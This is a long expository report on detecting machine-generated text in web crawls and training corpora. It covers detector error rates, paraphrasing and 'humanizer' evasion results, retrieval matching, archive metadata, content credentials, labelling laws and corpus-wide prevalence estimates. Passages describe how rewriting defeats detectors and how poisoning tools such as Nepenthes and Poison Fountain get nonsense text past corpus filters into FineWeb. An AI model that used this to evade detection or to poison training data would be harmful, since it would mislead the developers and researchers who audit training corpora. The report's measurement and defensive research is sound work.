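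Errors of this kind also distort research into where a model's behaviour came from. Group B would account for about a quarter of the pages flagged at the most sensitive cut-off if 10% of the example corpus were machine-generated, and two-thirds if only 1% were. A researcher who treated every flagged page as machine-generated would mistake group B's habits for those of machines. For instance, if group B and a later model both wrote in an unusually formal and deferential way, it would seem from the flagged pages that the model had learned this style from earlier models. Retraining without those pages could appear to confirm this, because it would remove group B's writing along with the machine text.

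## Rewriting, imitation and missed machine text

Detectors also misclassify machine-generated text as human. This can happen when a person or program has reworded the text, or when the model was imitating someone's style.

### Why new wording lowers the score

Perplexity methods and trained classifiers both score text by its word choices. Rewriting replaces many of those choices but keeps most of the meaning, so it removes more of the evidence of machine generation than of the content.

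In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors on the same web documents with the same labels to separate wording from ideas. ProseLens took the full documents as input, while IdeaLens took only paraphrased outlines of their content. Seventeen computer scientists then wrote 50 stories from outlines of machine-written stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the new stories, Pangram 4 flagged 8% and ProseLens flagged none. Pangram 4 was right not to flag most of them, because people had chosen the words. But anyone relying on it to find a model's influence would have missed plots that a model had invented.

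When a program rewrites a text, its writing patterns replace those of the original writer. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on 100 human and 100 machine documents from the RAID benchmark, with five paraphrases of each. Before paraphrasing, the machine documents scored an average of 4.80 points higher than the human ones on Fast-DetectGPT, which gives higher scores to more machine-like text. Paraphrasing reduced the gap to 1.18 points and the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81.

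There is a general reason for this. If a rewriter R sees only the text and processes human and machine documents alike, it cannot add information about who wrote them, so the total variation distance (TV) cannot grow:

$$\mathrm{TV}(R(M),R(H))\le \mathrm{TV}(M,H)$$

No such rule holds when someone rewrites only the machine text. The comparison is then between R(M) and unaltered human writing, and that distance can be larger than the original one. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's answers, which did not lower any detector's AUROC. The small model had apparently added recognisable patterns of its own. A second, heavier rewrite moved many scores towards the cut-off, but not clearly into the range of human text.

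### The paraphrase experiments of 2023

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a large paraphrasing model on different English translations of the same novels. They used it to rewrite 300-token passages by three older language models, and set each detector to a false-positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, detected 70.3% of GPT-2's original passages, 28.7% after the lightest rewriting and 4.6% after the heaviest. Even watermark detection fell from 100% to 57.2%. By an automatic measure, 94% of the most heavily rewritten passages were at least as close in meaning to their originals as an average human paraphrase is.

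Some detectors did poorly even before the passages were rewritten. The version of GPTZero available then caught only 13.9% of the GPT-2 passages before rewriting and 1.2% after the heaviest rewriting.

Sadasivan and colleagues, whose theorem limits detection by total variation distance, also tested detectors on passages they had paraphrased several times. The AUROC of detectors like DetectGPT fell from 0.965 to 0.252. A score this far below 0.5 means the detectors usually rated the paraphrased machine text as more human-like than real human text. Reversing their ranking would have produced an AUROC of 0.748, so the wording still differed from human writing, but in the opposite direction from the one the detectors were built to detect. OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier held up better, with its detection rate falling from 100% to 60% at a 1% false-positive rate.

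These experiments showed that a detector's sensitivity to untouched machine text can be a poor predictor of its sensitivity to rewritten text. The percentages themselves are weak evidence of how well current detectors perform.

### Humanizers and current detectors

Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Jabarian and Imas ran every machine passage in their six-genre benchmark through one of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested another on scientific abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had revised or written from scratch. The table shows the share of machine text that each detector missed. Ranges cover different genres and source models.

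| Test | Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram, 2025 version | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | OriginalityAI | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2023–2025 | Pangram 3.2 | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 38.4% | 96.1% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–2015 | Pangram 3.2 | 19.4% | 98.5% |
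| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 44.2% | 96.0% |

Pangram thus looks almost immune to humanizers in one study and almost useless against them in the other. The two studies used different versions of Pangram, different texts and different humanizers, any of which could explain the contrast. The choice of humanizer can matter a great deal. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) ran the same 33 machine-written texts through 11 commercial humanizers. Seven commercial detectors rated the rewrites, and the average probability they gave to human authorship ranged from 0.13 for one humanizer to 0.96 for another. A detection rate for "humanized text" therefore means little unless the study names the humanizer.

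The rewrites sometimes change the content too. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and passages in quotation marks survived. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, and excluding those, the range was 11–58%. Only 20 documents per humanizer contained such details, so the individual figures are imprecise. Still, a later model trained on humanized pages could learn altered facts as well as altered wording.

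Rewritten machine text can still be told apart from human writing even when familiar detectors do badly. Wang and colleagues had an open humanizer rewrite machine-styled versions of American government texts. Jev, a general-purpose decision model, separated the results from the human originals with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.654 for Binoculars. However, at an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals, which is far too many for use on a crawl.

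Detection also depends on whose text the model rewrites. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on matched texts from four open models, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two detectors caught 91–94% of text that a model had written directly and 78–83% of that text after the same model had rewritten it. When the models rewrote human text, the detectors caught only 15–31%. The models had changed the human texts much more than their own, so the difference may come from the amount of rewriting as well as from the original author.

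The human texts that a model rewrote count as AI-edited. Pangram 3.2, a trained commercial classifier, seems to detect such text more often than these two open methods do. It flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that Gemini had only revised, although some of their authors may already have used a model.

### Epoch AI's test of plain prompts and imitation

A model can also avoid its usual wording while it writes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how much this affects the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026.

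Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 well-known authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages and wrote a new piece in that author's style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a plain prompt of a few words. This gave 297 machine passages under each condition.

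| Passages | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Style imitation, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors almost always caught text from the plain prompts, in every genre, so scientific writing was hard to detect only when the models were imitating scientists. Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 of 33. Such figures are rough because each combination of genre and model had so few passages.

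Some of the misses were verdicts of "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as misses because no passage had two authors. If "mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram missed 6.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 8.8%. A developer who wanted to remove every page with any sign of machine writing would use these lower rates.

Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools, editing by people or texts of other lengths. It used only the detectors' default verdicts, so its results don't show how many imitations a different cut-off would catch. The choice of authors may also have helped the models. They were probably trained on a good deal of these well-known writers' work, and might imitate an unknown person less well from the same five passages.

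The test matters for crawls because many people ask a model to imitate a style without thinking about detectors. A company may give a chatbot samples of its house style, and a blogger may paste in old posts so that a new one sounds like them. Detection rates measured on plainly prompted text would overstate how many of these pages a detector catches.

### Ordinary rewriting on the web

In everyday publishing, people make most of the changes that research on rewriting usually describes as attacks, and they need not care whether a detector would recognise the result. An editor cuts a chatbot's introduction and replaces its vague adjectives. A shop translates its product descriptions for customers abroad. A site owner rewords an article to include search phrases or to make it differ from similar pages.

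The evidence on translation is limited but points the same way. Perrone and Romano report that in earlier research, classifiers that had been almost perfect lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when ChatGPT's answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased without changing their content. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) tested detectors on text that had been translated into another language and back. Three were less than 75% accurate, as they were on paraphrased and humanized text. Those scores also include errors on human text processed the same way. *DAMAGE* (2025) cites research in which some detectors withstood repeated translation much better than others.

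The documents a detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample of the machine text in a crawl. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 machine-generated pages, and people have rewritten or translated 200 of them. A detector catches 95% of the untouched pages and 40% of the altered ones. It then misses 160 pages, of which 120 are altered.

| Machine-generated pages | Total | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
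| Published as the model wrote them | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Rewritten or translated | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |

Altered pages are 20% of the total but 75% of the pages that the detector misses. If r is the share of altered pages, and s₁ and s₀ are the detector's sensitivities to altered and untouched pages, the general formula is

$$\text{share altered among the missed}=\frac{r(1-s_1)}{r(1-s_1)+(1-r)(1-s_0)}$$

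A better detector does not necessarily make the missed pages more typical. If it caught 99% of the untouched pages and 60% of the altered ones, it would miss only 88 pages, but 80 of them (91%) would be altered.

A researcher who studies the flagged pages to learn what machine text on the web is like could be misled. In the example, fewer than 10% of those pages are altered, so the researcher would see mostly raw chatbot prose and might wrongly assume that the missed pages look the same. Detectors are also known to miss very short pages, text from unfamiliar models and imitations of scientific prose more often than average, which skews the sample further.

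The processing that turns a crawl into a training corpus may increase the imbalance. FineWeb's processing, for example, removed near-copies. When a hundred sites publish the same machine-written article, this step leaves one copy if the text is unchanged, but may leave all hundred versions if each site has reworded it thoroughly. Rewritten pages could then form a larger share of the machine text in the corpus than in the crawl, and a detector would be most likely to miss those pages. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

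A developer who deletes every flagged page therefore changes the kind of machine text in the corpus as well as the amount. The remaining machine text has less of the models' typical phrasing but still has much of the same content. If a later model learns opinions from the content of its training documents, it can still learn them from reworded pages.

### Matching a page against stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a reply to paraphrasing that does not depend on style. A company that offers a language model stores everything the model writes. When someone submits a text y, the company compares it with each stored output yᵢ and flags it if the closest match exceeds a threshold T:

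$$\text{flag } y \quad\text{if}\quad \max_i\ \mathrm{similarity}(y,y_i)>T$$

This method compares a text's content with the company's stored outputs, and a paraphrase mostly preserves content. The theorem on TV does not limit the method, because it applies to judgements based on wording alone and the stored outputs are additional evidence. The company would still recognise its model's text even if the model wrote exactly like a person.

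In a test with 15 million stored passages, the method caught 97.3% of paraphrases of book-like text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It worked best with at least 50 tokens and caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases with only 20. Searching by shared words worked better than comparing numerical representations of meaning.

Larger databases make detection harder because human text is more likely to resemble a stored output by chance. When the database grew from one million to 15 million passages, detection fell by one point on books and by almost ten on Wikipedia. ChatGPT alone received about two billion visits a month in 2023, so a real database would soon be more than a hundred times larger than the largest one tested. Storage would be manageable, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's answers would take up about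 five terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk.

Repeated rewriting weakens this method as well. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 100% to below 60% by paraphrasing the same text several times. A page that different people translated, shortened and reworded might also differ too much from the stored version to be matched.

A match can also make human text look machine-generated. Models sometimes reproduce human text that they learned in training, such as the Gettysburg Address, and users may paste in an article and ask for light corrections. In either case, the stored output could match the human original. If a crawl captured the page before the model produced the matching output, the page cannot have come from that output. A match is much better evidence when the output is older than the captured page, although both texts may still go back to an earlier human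 source.

Company records can help identify machine text in an old crawl only if they already exist. A company that deleted its model's answers from 2023 cannot recreate them, because the words were generated partly at random and the prompts may be gone too. Krishna and colleagues noted that OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days after users opted out of having them stored, but a month of records cannot help with a crawl several years old. Each company can also recognise only its own model's text, and there is no central record of what people generate with open models on their own computers.

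Privacy is another obstacle because a service that answers questions about stored conversations could reveal what users discussed. Outsiders can search only the small collections that users have made public, such as the roughly 43,000 chatbot responses that Krishna and colleagues added to one of their test databases.

A company that did keep its records could list many of the archived pages that contain its model's text, including edited ones, and count how many of them a detector misses. That would measure the detector's sensitivity on real web pages, which researchers now have to estimate from texts they generated themselves. Such records would also help with the case of Kimi K3, which sometimes called itself Claude. If Anthropic had kept enough of Claude's answers, it could search the crawls for pages that reproduced them. Finding many such pages would make the innocent explanation more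 plausible, but it would not show that Moonshot had trained K3 on them.

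## What crawl archives record about where a page came from

If a company has deleted its model's outputs, a researcher has to rely on whatever the archive stored along with a page's text. A crawl record contains a lot about how the crawler obtained the page, but almost nothing about how the text was written.

### The contents of a record

A WARC file contains the page's HTML, the crawler's request and the headers that the server sent back. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) also describes WAT files, which contain details such as the headers and the page's links in an easily analysed form. Crawls from before summer 2013 use an older format that lacks the headers.

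A sample record published by Common Crawl, from a text-only WET file, contains the URL of a health provider's page about emergency services, the capture time (15:30:35 UTC on 4 December 2013) and the length of the text. It also contains a digest, a short code that is computed from the content and changes if the content does.

A crawl record has no field for the author, the program that produced the wording or earlier drafts. The HTML often includes a byline, but the site's owner supplies it and the crawler does not check it. He et al., who built the website classifier DeGenTWeb, found 18 sites with mostly machine-generated text that shared one advertising account. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with a machine-generated portrait, and the sites had more than 290,000 posts in total.

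The stored page may also be incomplete. Common Crawl cut off files at 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 MiB. Its crawler does not open pages in a browser, so a page that loads its text with a script may have hardly any text in the archive.

### Capture dates and publication dates

The capture time is the one date in the record that the page's owner cannot choose. The text can be no newer than its capture, so a page captured before 2022 cannot contain output from ChatGPT or any later model. An early capture does not prove that a person wrote every word, because older models, template programs and machine translation had already put text on the web. Research cited by He and colleagues found that much of the web in less widely used languages was machine-translated.

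A capture from 2025 is far less informative, because the page may date from 2009 or from the day before the crawl. A researcher can infer little from the capture date beyond how common machine text is in that crawl. A page's first appearance in the archive does not show when it went online either, since each crawl covers only part of the web.

Publication dates would help, but few pages provide one in a form a program can easily read. Pew Research Center found a publication date field in the HTML of only 10–15% of the pages in each crawl it sampled, and it warns that these pages are not a random subset. Many are probably news articles and blog posts, because their publishing software often adds the field automatically.

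Publishers can also enter false dates. He and colleagues used a program to estimate when each page was last modified, and discarded the 2.5% of pages whose estimate was later than the capture or came from a copyright notice. This removes only obvious errors, so a page written in 2024 but dated 2015 would pass.

Older captures of the same address are better evidence. If a page in a 2025 crawl has the same text as a capture from 2021, the text is older than ChatGPT. If the text has changed, the new version went online between the two captures, which narrows down the models that could have written it.

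An old address may have a new owner, so the researcher has to compare the texts themselves. HackySackGame.com was an unused domain in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit organisation in 1997 and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. He et al. examined 1,669 machine-dominated sites that appeared in search results and had archived pages from before 2023. A third of them had looked unused before ChatGPT or had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022, compared with about 6% of the other sites in the search results.

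### Content credentials and watermarks

Content credentials are signed records, called manifests, of how someone made or changed a file. An industry coalition, C2PA, sets their format. An image file can contain its own manifest, but plain text has no obvious place for one. C2PA's implementation guidance gives text as an example of a format that does not support embedding, and suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository. The server can then point to the manifest in a header. A WARC file would preserve that pointer, but the manifest might be gone by the time anyone looked for it.

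C2PA has also defined ways to put manifests into text. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes one that encodes each byte of the manifest as one of Unicode's 256 variation selectors, which are invisible characters. According to the documentation for *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters survive copying and pasting. For web pages, the C2PA specification offers a script or link element in the HTML. A WARC file would preserve that element, but a WET file or a training corpus that keeps only the main text would not.

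None of this helps with old pages that nobody signed. Someone could now sign a page from 2023, but the signature would prove only what the signer claimed when signing it. A watermark cannot help either, because it has to be put in through the choice of words as the text is generated.

### Labelling laws

Laws now require companies to mark machine-generated text, but only new text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December.

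The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that nobody has to retroactively mark output from before 2 August 2026. The Commission encourages people who hold or distribute older, unlabelled deep fakes to label them, but does not extend this to older text. China's labelling rules require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, but they took effect on 1 September 2025, which was also too late for the crawls of 2023 and 2024.

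Future crawls will probably still contain a lot of unmarked machine text. The EU's marking duty does not cover source code, very short outputs or systems that only assist with standard editing, and providers do not have to keep a full history of a text's origin and changes. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata and requires a watermark only for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. About a fifth of the usable pages in the August 2026 crawl were shorter than that. The code also makes logging model outputs optional, although logs would let companies recognise many reworded texts.

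People who publish machine text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the code, publishers do not have to record the review of each text, so a later researcher may not be able to tell whether an unlabelled article is human writing or reviewed machine text.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. Marking could help trace Claude's text in future crawls, but it cannot help with Kimi K3, the model that sometimes called itself Claude, because Moonshot released K3 in July, before the marking duty began.

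### Leftover phrases

Some pages contain accidental evidence that a model wrote them. After ChatGPT's release, the car-maintenance guides on RAMIndustries.com all began with the marker that chatbots put before a block of HTML code. Someone had almost certainly pasted in a model's answers without removing the marker.

A leftover chatbot phrase at the start of an article is strong evidence that a model wrote at least part of it, unless the phrase is in quotation marks, since many human writers discuss chatbots. The absence of such phrases is only weak evidence that a human wrote the article, because a publisher can easily delete them.

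### Judging a site by many of its pages

DeGenTWeb classifies a whole site from 15 of its pages. It extracts each page's main text and drops pages that are too short, fail rules meant to exclude non-prose text, or mostly repeat other pages on the site. It then summarises the remaining pages' Binoculars scores by every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th, and a linear classifier uses these nine numbers to classify the site.

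No list of machine-written websites existed to test this on, so He and colleagues made one. They took 10,000 sites from an October 2014 crawl as human examples. For 1,172 of them, a language model described each page and then wrote a new main text from the description alone, while the menus and layout stayed the same. They trained and tested the classifier 30 times on different halves of the data. In 90% of these trials, the error rates were no higher than those in the table.

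| Pages used | Human sites wrongly labelled | Machine sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Only those with at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Also excluding text other than prose | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Also excluding mostly repeated text | 0.12% | 1.5% |

Choosing suitable pages thus made a large difference. It also limits the method's coverage, since only about a fifth of pages from recent crawls passed all the filters.

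DeGenTWeb's miss rate was only slightly higher for the sites that He and colleagues built in 2025 with the commercial tools Wix (2.2%) and B12 (2.6%). DeGenTWeb labelled no more than three of 328 sites as machine-dominated in any trial where a model had only polished the original text. That was intentional, but it means the method gives no information about AI-edited sites. One of the human-written sites it mislabelled hosts the Bible, a text that language models have learned well from their training data.

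He and colleagues then applied DeGenTWeb to 117,069 sites from crawls between 2020 and July 2026, and it labelled 8,526 of them (7.3%) as machine-dominated. If the error rate from 2014 still holds, at most about 140 of those labels are wrong. The share rose from 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026.

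That drop probably does not mean people stopped making such sites. He and colleagues also built test sites with nine models released in 2026, and DeGenTWeb recognised none of the sites made by five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. Replacing Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector would probably fix this, but classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 instead of about $300.

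Machine-dominated sites were also common in search results. They made up 13.6% of the 18,169 sites classified from Bing's results for 10,000 how-to questions, and at least one appeared in the top 20 results for 63.5% of the questions.

Page dates can show when a site changed. He et al. compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites that had at least four of each. On 4,774 sites (14%), scores were clearly more machine-like after ChatGPT's release. When they randomly shuffled the dates of each site's pages, only 334 sites on average passed the same test. Chance cannot explain most of the changes, although a new human writer with a plainer style could explain some.

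The HTML offers weaker clues. Among sites with identifiable advertising accounts or affiliate tags, 17.3% of machine-dominated sites and 8.8% of the others shared an advertising account with another site. A shared account therefore roughly doubles the odds that a site is machine-dominated, which at a prevalence of 7.3% raises the probability to only about 13%. Many owners also run both kinds of site, since 24 of the 85 groups linked by a shared account or tag included sites that were not machine-dominated.

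### A nonsense page traced into FineWeb

Researchers can trace a page from the program that wrote it to a training corpus if they know the program's web address. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anti-AI in the Wild* with pages that opponents of AI had made for crawlers. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages. The pages contain text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words tended to follow the previous ones in a sample text. Another tool, Poison Fountain, supplies fluent text and code with deliberate errors.

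Zhang and colleagues collected possible addresses for such tools from Reddit and narrowed them down to eight. They looked up each one in Common Crawl's index and checked the archived pages. Three of the eight had output in the crawls from January to June 2026, with 704 captures of 564 different documents. The researchers found Poison Fountain's output by its address, which a search for a known text could not have done because the tool generates a new text for every request.

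Zhang and colleagues next searched FineWeb, the public corpus documented by Penedo and colleagues. FineWeb covered crawls up to June 2025, in which Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages. They searched the FineWeb documents from two of these crawls, which together contained 36 of the captures, and found one Nepenthes page. The page contained nonsense about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp matched that of Common Crawl's capture to the second.

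The filtering results matter more than any single page, which has no practical importance for a corpus of that size. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filters of three public text corpora and measured how much of each kind of text passed through them.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
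| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Random pages from raw crawls | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters removed most of Poison Fountain's nonsense text, but they also removed most ordinary pages, partly because only 28% of those were in English. They removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation, which Poison Fountain's text often resembles. The filters for StarCoder2, a corpus of computer code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they sampled and in 65.2% of the part that passed the filters, so filtering hardly changed the error rate.

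Whether a page passed FineWeb's filters often depended on its formatting. Most pages from another maze, built by a blogger, passed. When Zhang and colleagues copied that maze's layout and filled it with Markov text, 91.9% of their pages passed, but only 16.4% did after they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs. Filters that miss such obvious nonsense are unlikely to pick out well-written chatbot prose, which has neither the odd formatting nor the broken sentences.

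### Lost and recoverable records

The trace into FineWeb worked because the tool's operator had disclosed its address and FineWeb's makers had kept the capture times. Most machine-written pages have no such disclosure. The table lists the records that could help trace a page in an old crawl.

| Record | Who might have it | Can a researcher get it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stored outputs | The company that ran the model | Only if the company kept them and allows a search |
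| Watermark or signed manifest | The page itself | No, if the page never had one |
| Drafts and editing history | The site's owner | Only if the owner kept them and cooperates |
| Earlier versions of the page | Common Crawl, the Internet Archive | Often, but with gaps |
| Other pages from the same site | Common Crawl, the Internet Archive | Often, but with gaps |
| Link between a crawl record and a training document | The maker of the corpus | Yes for FineWeb, not for unreleased corpora |

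The first three could have shown who or what wrote a page. The archived versions are mainly useful for ruling out recent models as the author. For example, a developer could keep only the pages in a 2025 crawl whose text also appears in crawls from before 2022. That set would contain almost no language-model text, but it would leave out everything people have written since.

The link between crawl records and training documents matters most for explaining a model's behaviour. Suppose someone compiled a reliable list of archived pages that Claude had written. Anyone could check the list against FineWeb, but only Moonshot could check it against K3's training data unless the company released that data.

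## Estimates of the machine-generated share of whole corpora

A researcher can estimate what share of a corpus is machine-generated without knowing which pages those are. Pew Research Center ran two Pangram detectors, the open model and the commercial version 3.3, on the same 62,370 pages. The detectors classified about 4% of the pages (roughly 2,500) differently, but the total shares they flagged were fairly close because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Some errors do not cancel out, such as when a detector misses many more machine-generated pages than it wrongly flags. A researcher who knows the average size of these errors can correct the estimate for them.

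### Correcting the flagged share

The correction used earlier on an invented corpus of 1,000 documents has a general form. If π is the prevalence, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and F the flagged share, then

$$F=s\pi+f(1-\pi)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and also use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector flags 26,000 of 100,000 pages, with a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 0.725. The formula gives about 31,600 machine-generated pages. The detector caught 22,900 of them, missed 8,700 and wrongly flagged 3,100 human pages.

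The result depends heavily on the two error rates, as these invented cases show.

| Flagged share | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 4.5% | 0.725 | 32% |
| 26% | 4.5% | 0.899 | 25% |
| 26% | 3% | 0.725 | 33% |
| 26% | 7% | 0.725 | 29% |
| 5.5% | 3% | 0.725 | 3.6% |
| 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.725 | 1.5% |
| 5.5% | 7% | 0.725 | below zero |

Both sensitivities in the table are real figures for the open Pangram model on fully machine-generated English text. The higher one, 0.899, includes test texts from EditLens, a collection whose training portion Pangram Labs used to build the model. Visokay and colleagues excluded those texts, which lowered the figure to 0.725. They calculate that keeping the texts would have understated prevalence by roughly 20%.

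In early crawls, where machine text is rare, the false-positive rate matters most, and a small error in that rate can more than double the estimate or make it negative. In recent crawls, sensitivity matters more. A larger sample does not correct an error in either one. With 72,000 independent pages, random variation would move the 32% estimate by less than half a percentage point, while the choice between the two sensitivities moves it by more than six points.

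### Counting words instead of flagging pages

The same arithmetic works without a detector. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine sentences. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a collection, then a fifth of those in the collection are machine-generated, because (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 0.2. In 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated how much of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences a model had modified. They used shifts in word frequencies and did not have to label individual reviews.

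This method assumes that the word's frequency stays constant over time in both human and machine text, which is doubtful on the web. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center found that 27 words and phrases that chatbots favour appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in 2026. Over the same period, the share of all .com pages that its detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Em dashes were slightly rarer in early 2024 than in early 2023 but had doubled by 2026. An estimate based only on the vocabulary list would therefore have shown almost no growth between early 2024 and 2026, and one based only on em dashes would have missed the growth before early 2024.

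### The largest estimate so far

Visokay and colleagues combined detector results with a statistical model of the detectors' errors. They analysed 5,118,347 pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. For each crawl, they divided web domains into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked sites link to a site. They included all of the top tier's domains, about 900, and a random sample of domains from each other tier, then drew random pages from each chosen domain. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which made up 58% of all captures.

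They ran the open Pangram model on every page and Binoculars on pages with English text. Their statistical model treats each page's true status as unknown. If the two detectors have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the probability that both flag a page is

$$P(\text{both flag})=\pi s_1s_2+(1-\pi)f_1f_2$$

Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of verdicts. The statistical model finds the prevalences and error rates that best fit all the verdicts together. Its information on false positives comes from the crawls before 2022, and its information on sensitivity from three benchmark collections. Prevalence can differ by language, text length, PageRank tier and type of domain. Visokay and colleagues then weighted each kind of page by its share of the crawl, so that deliberately oversampling central sites would not distort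 the total.

For August 2026, this gives a prevalence of 23.6%, counting both machine-generated and AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
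| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| At least 300 words | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two least central tiers, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, contain 70.5% of the pages and account for about 79% of the growth since the end of 2021. Differences in language, length and tier account for only a small part of the gap between .com and .gov, which narrowed from 23.6 to 18.9 points when Visokay and colleagues gave both the same mix of all three.

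The length comparison is less reliable. The statistical model assumes that the detectors catch the same share of machine text on short pages as on long ones, but detectors generally do worse on short texts. Some of the difference between long and short pages may therefore come from machine text that the detectors missed.

### Weak points in the error model

The estimate for pages without English is the least reliable. The open Pangram model had a sensitivity of only 0.363 on benchmark texts in languages other than English. Pangram 4 detected 70.8% of the same texts, so the open model was missing detectable machine text. The correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so at the open model's sensitivity, each extra percentage point of flagged pages adds nearly three points to the estimate. Only one detector scored these pages, and more than half of the sampled pages were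 in languages that the validation texts did not cover. Depending on the assumptions, the estimate for these pages ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%.

On English pages, the two detectors tend to miss the same machine-generated texts. The statistical model assumes that their misses are independent, in which case both would miss about 8% of the machine-generated texts from the RAID benchmark. The published counts imply that both missed about 13%. The model therefore gives a double miss too much weight as evidence of human writing, which lowers the prevalence estimate. Visokay and colleagues expect the effect to be limited but have not measured it.

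Binoculars also adds little information, so in practice the headline figure depends mostly on one detector. Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that the open Pangram model flagged in the latest crawls, far below its sensitivity on any of the benchmarks.

That detector's sensitivity on English web pages is also uncertain. The fitted statistical model implies a sensitivity of at least 0.97 on some English pages from the control crawls, because sensitivity minus the false-positive rate reaches 0.97 there. The adjustment for later crawls lowers sensitivity to about 0.93. If it were 0.725, the benchmark average for fully machine-generated text, the simple correction would put the share for English-only pages at about 43% instead of 32.8%. The benchmarks can't show which value is closer to the truth, because the detector's sensitivity to generated or edited English text ranged from 0.66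 to 1.00 across the collections it had not trained on.

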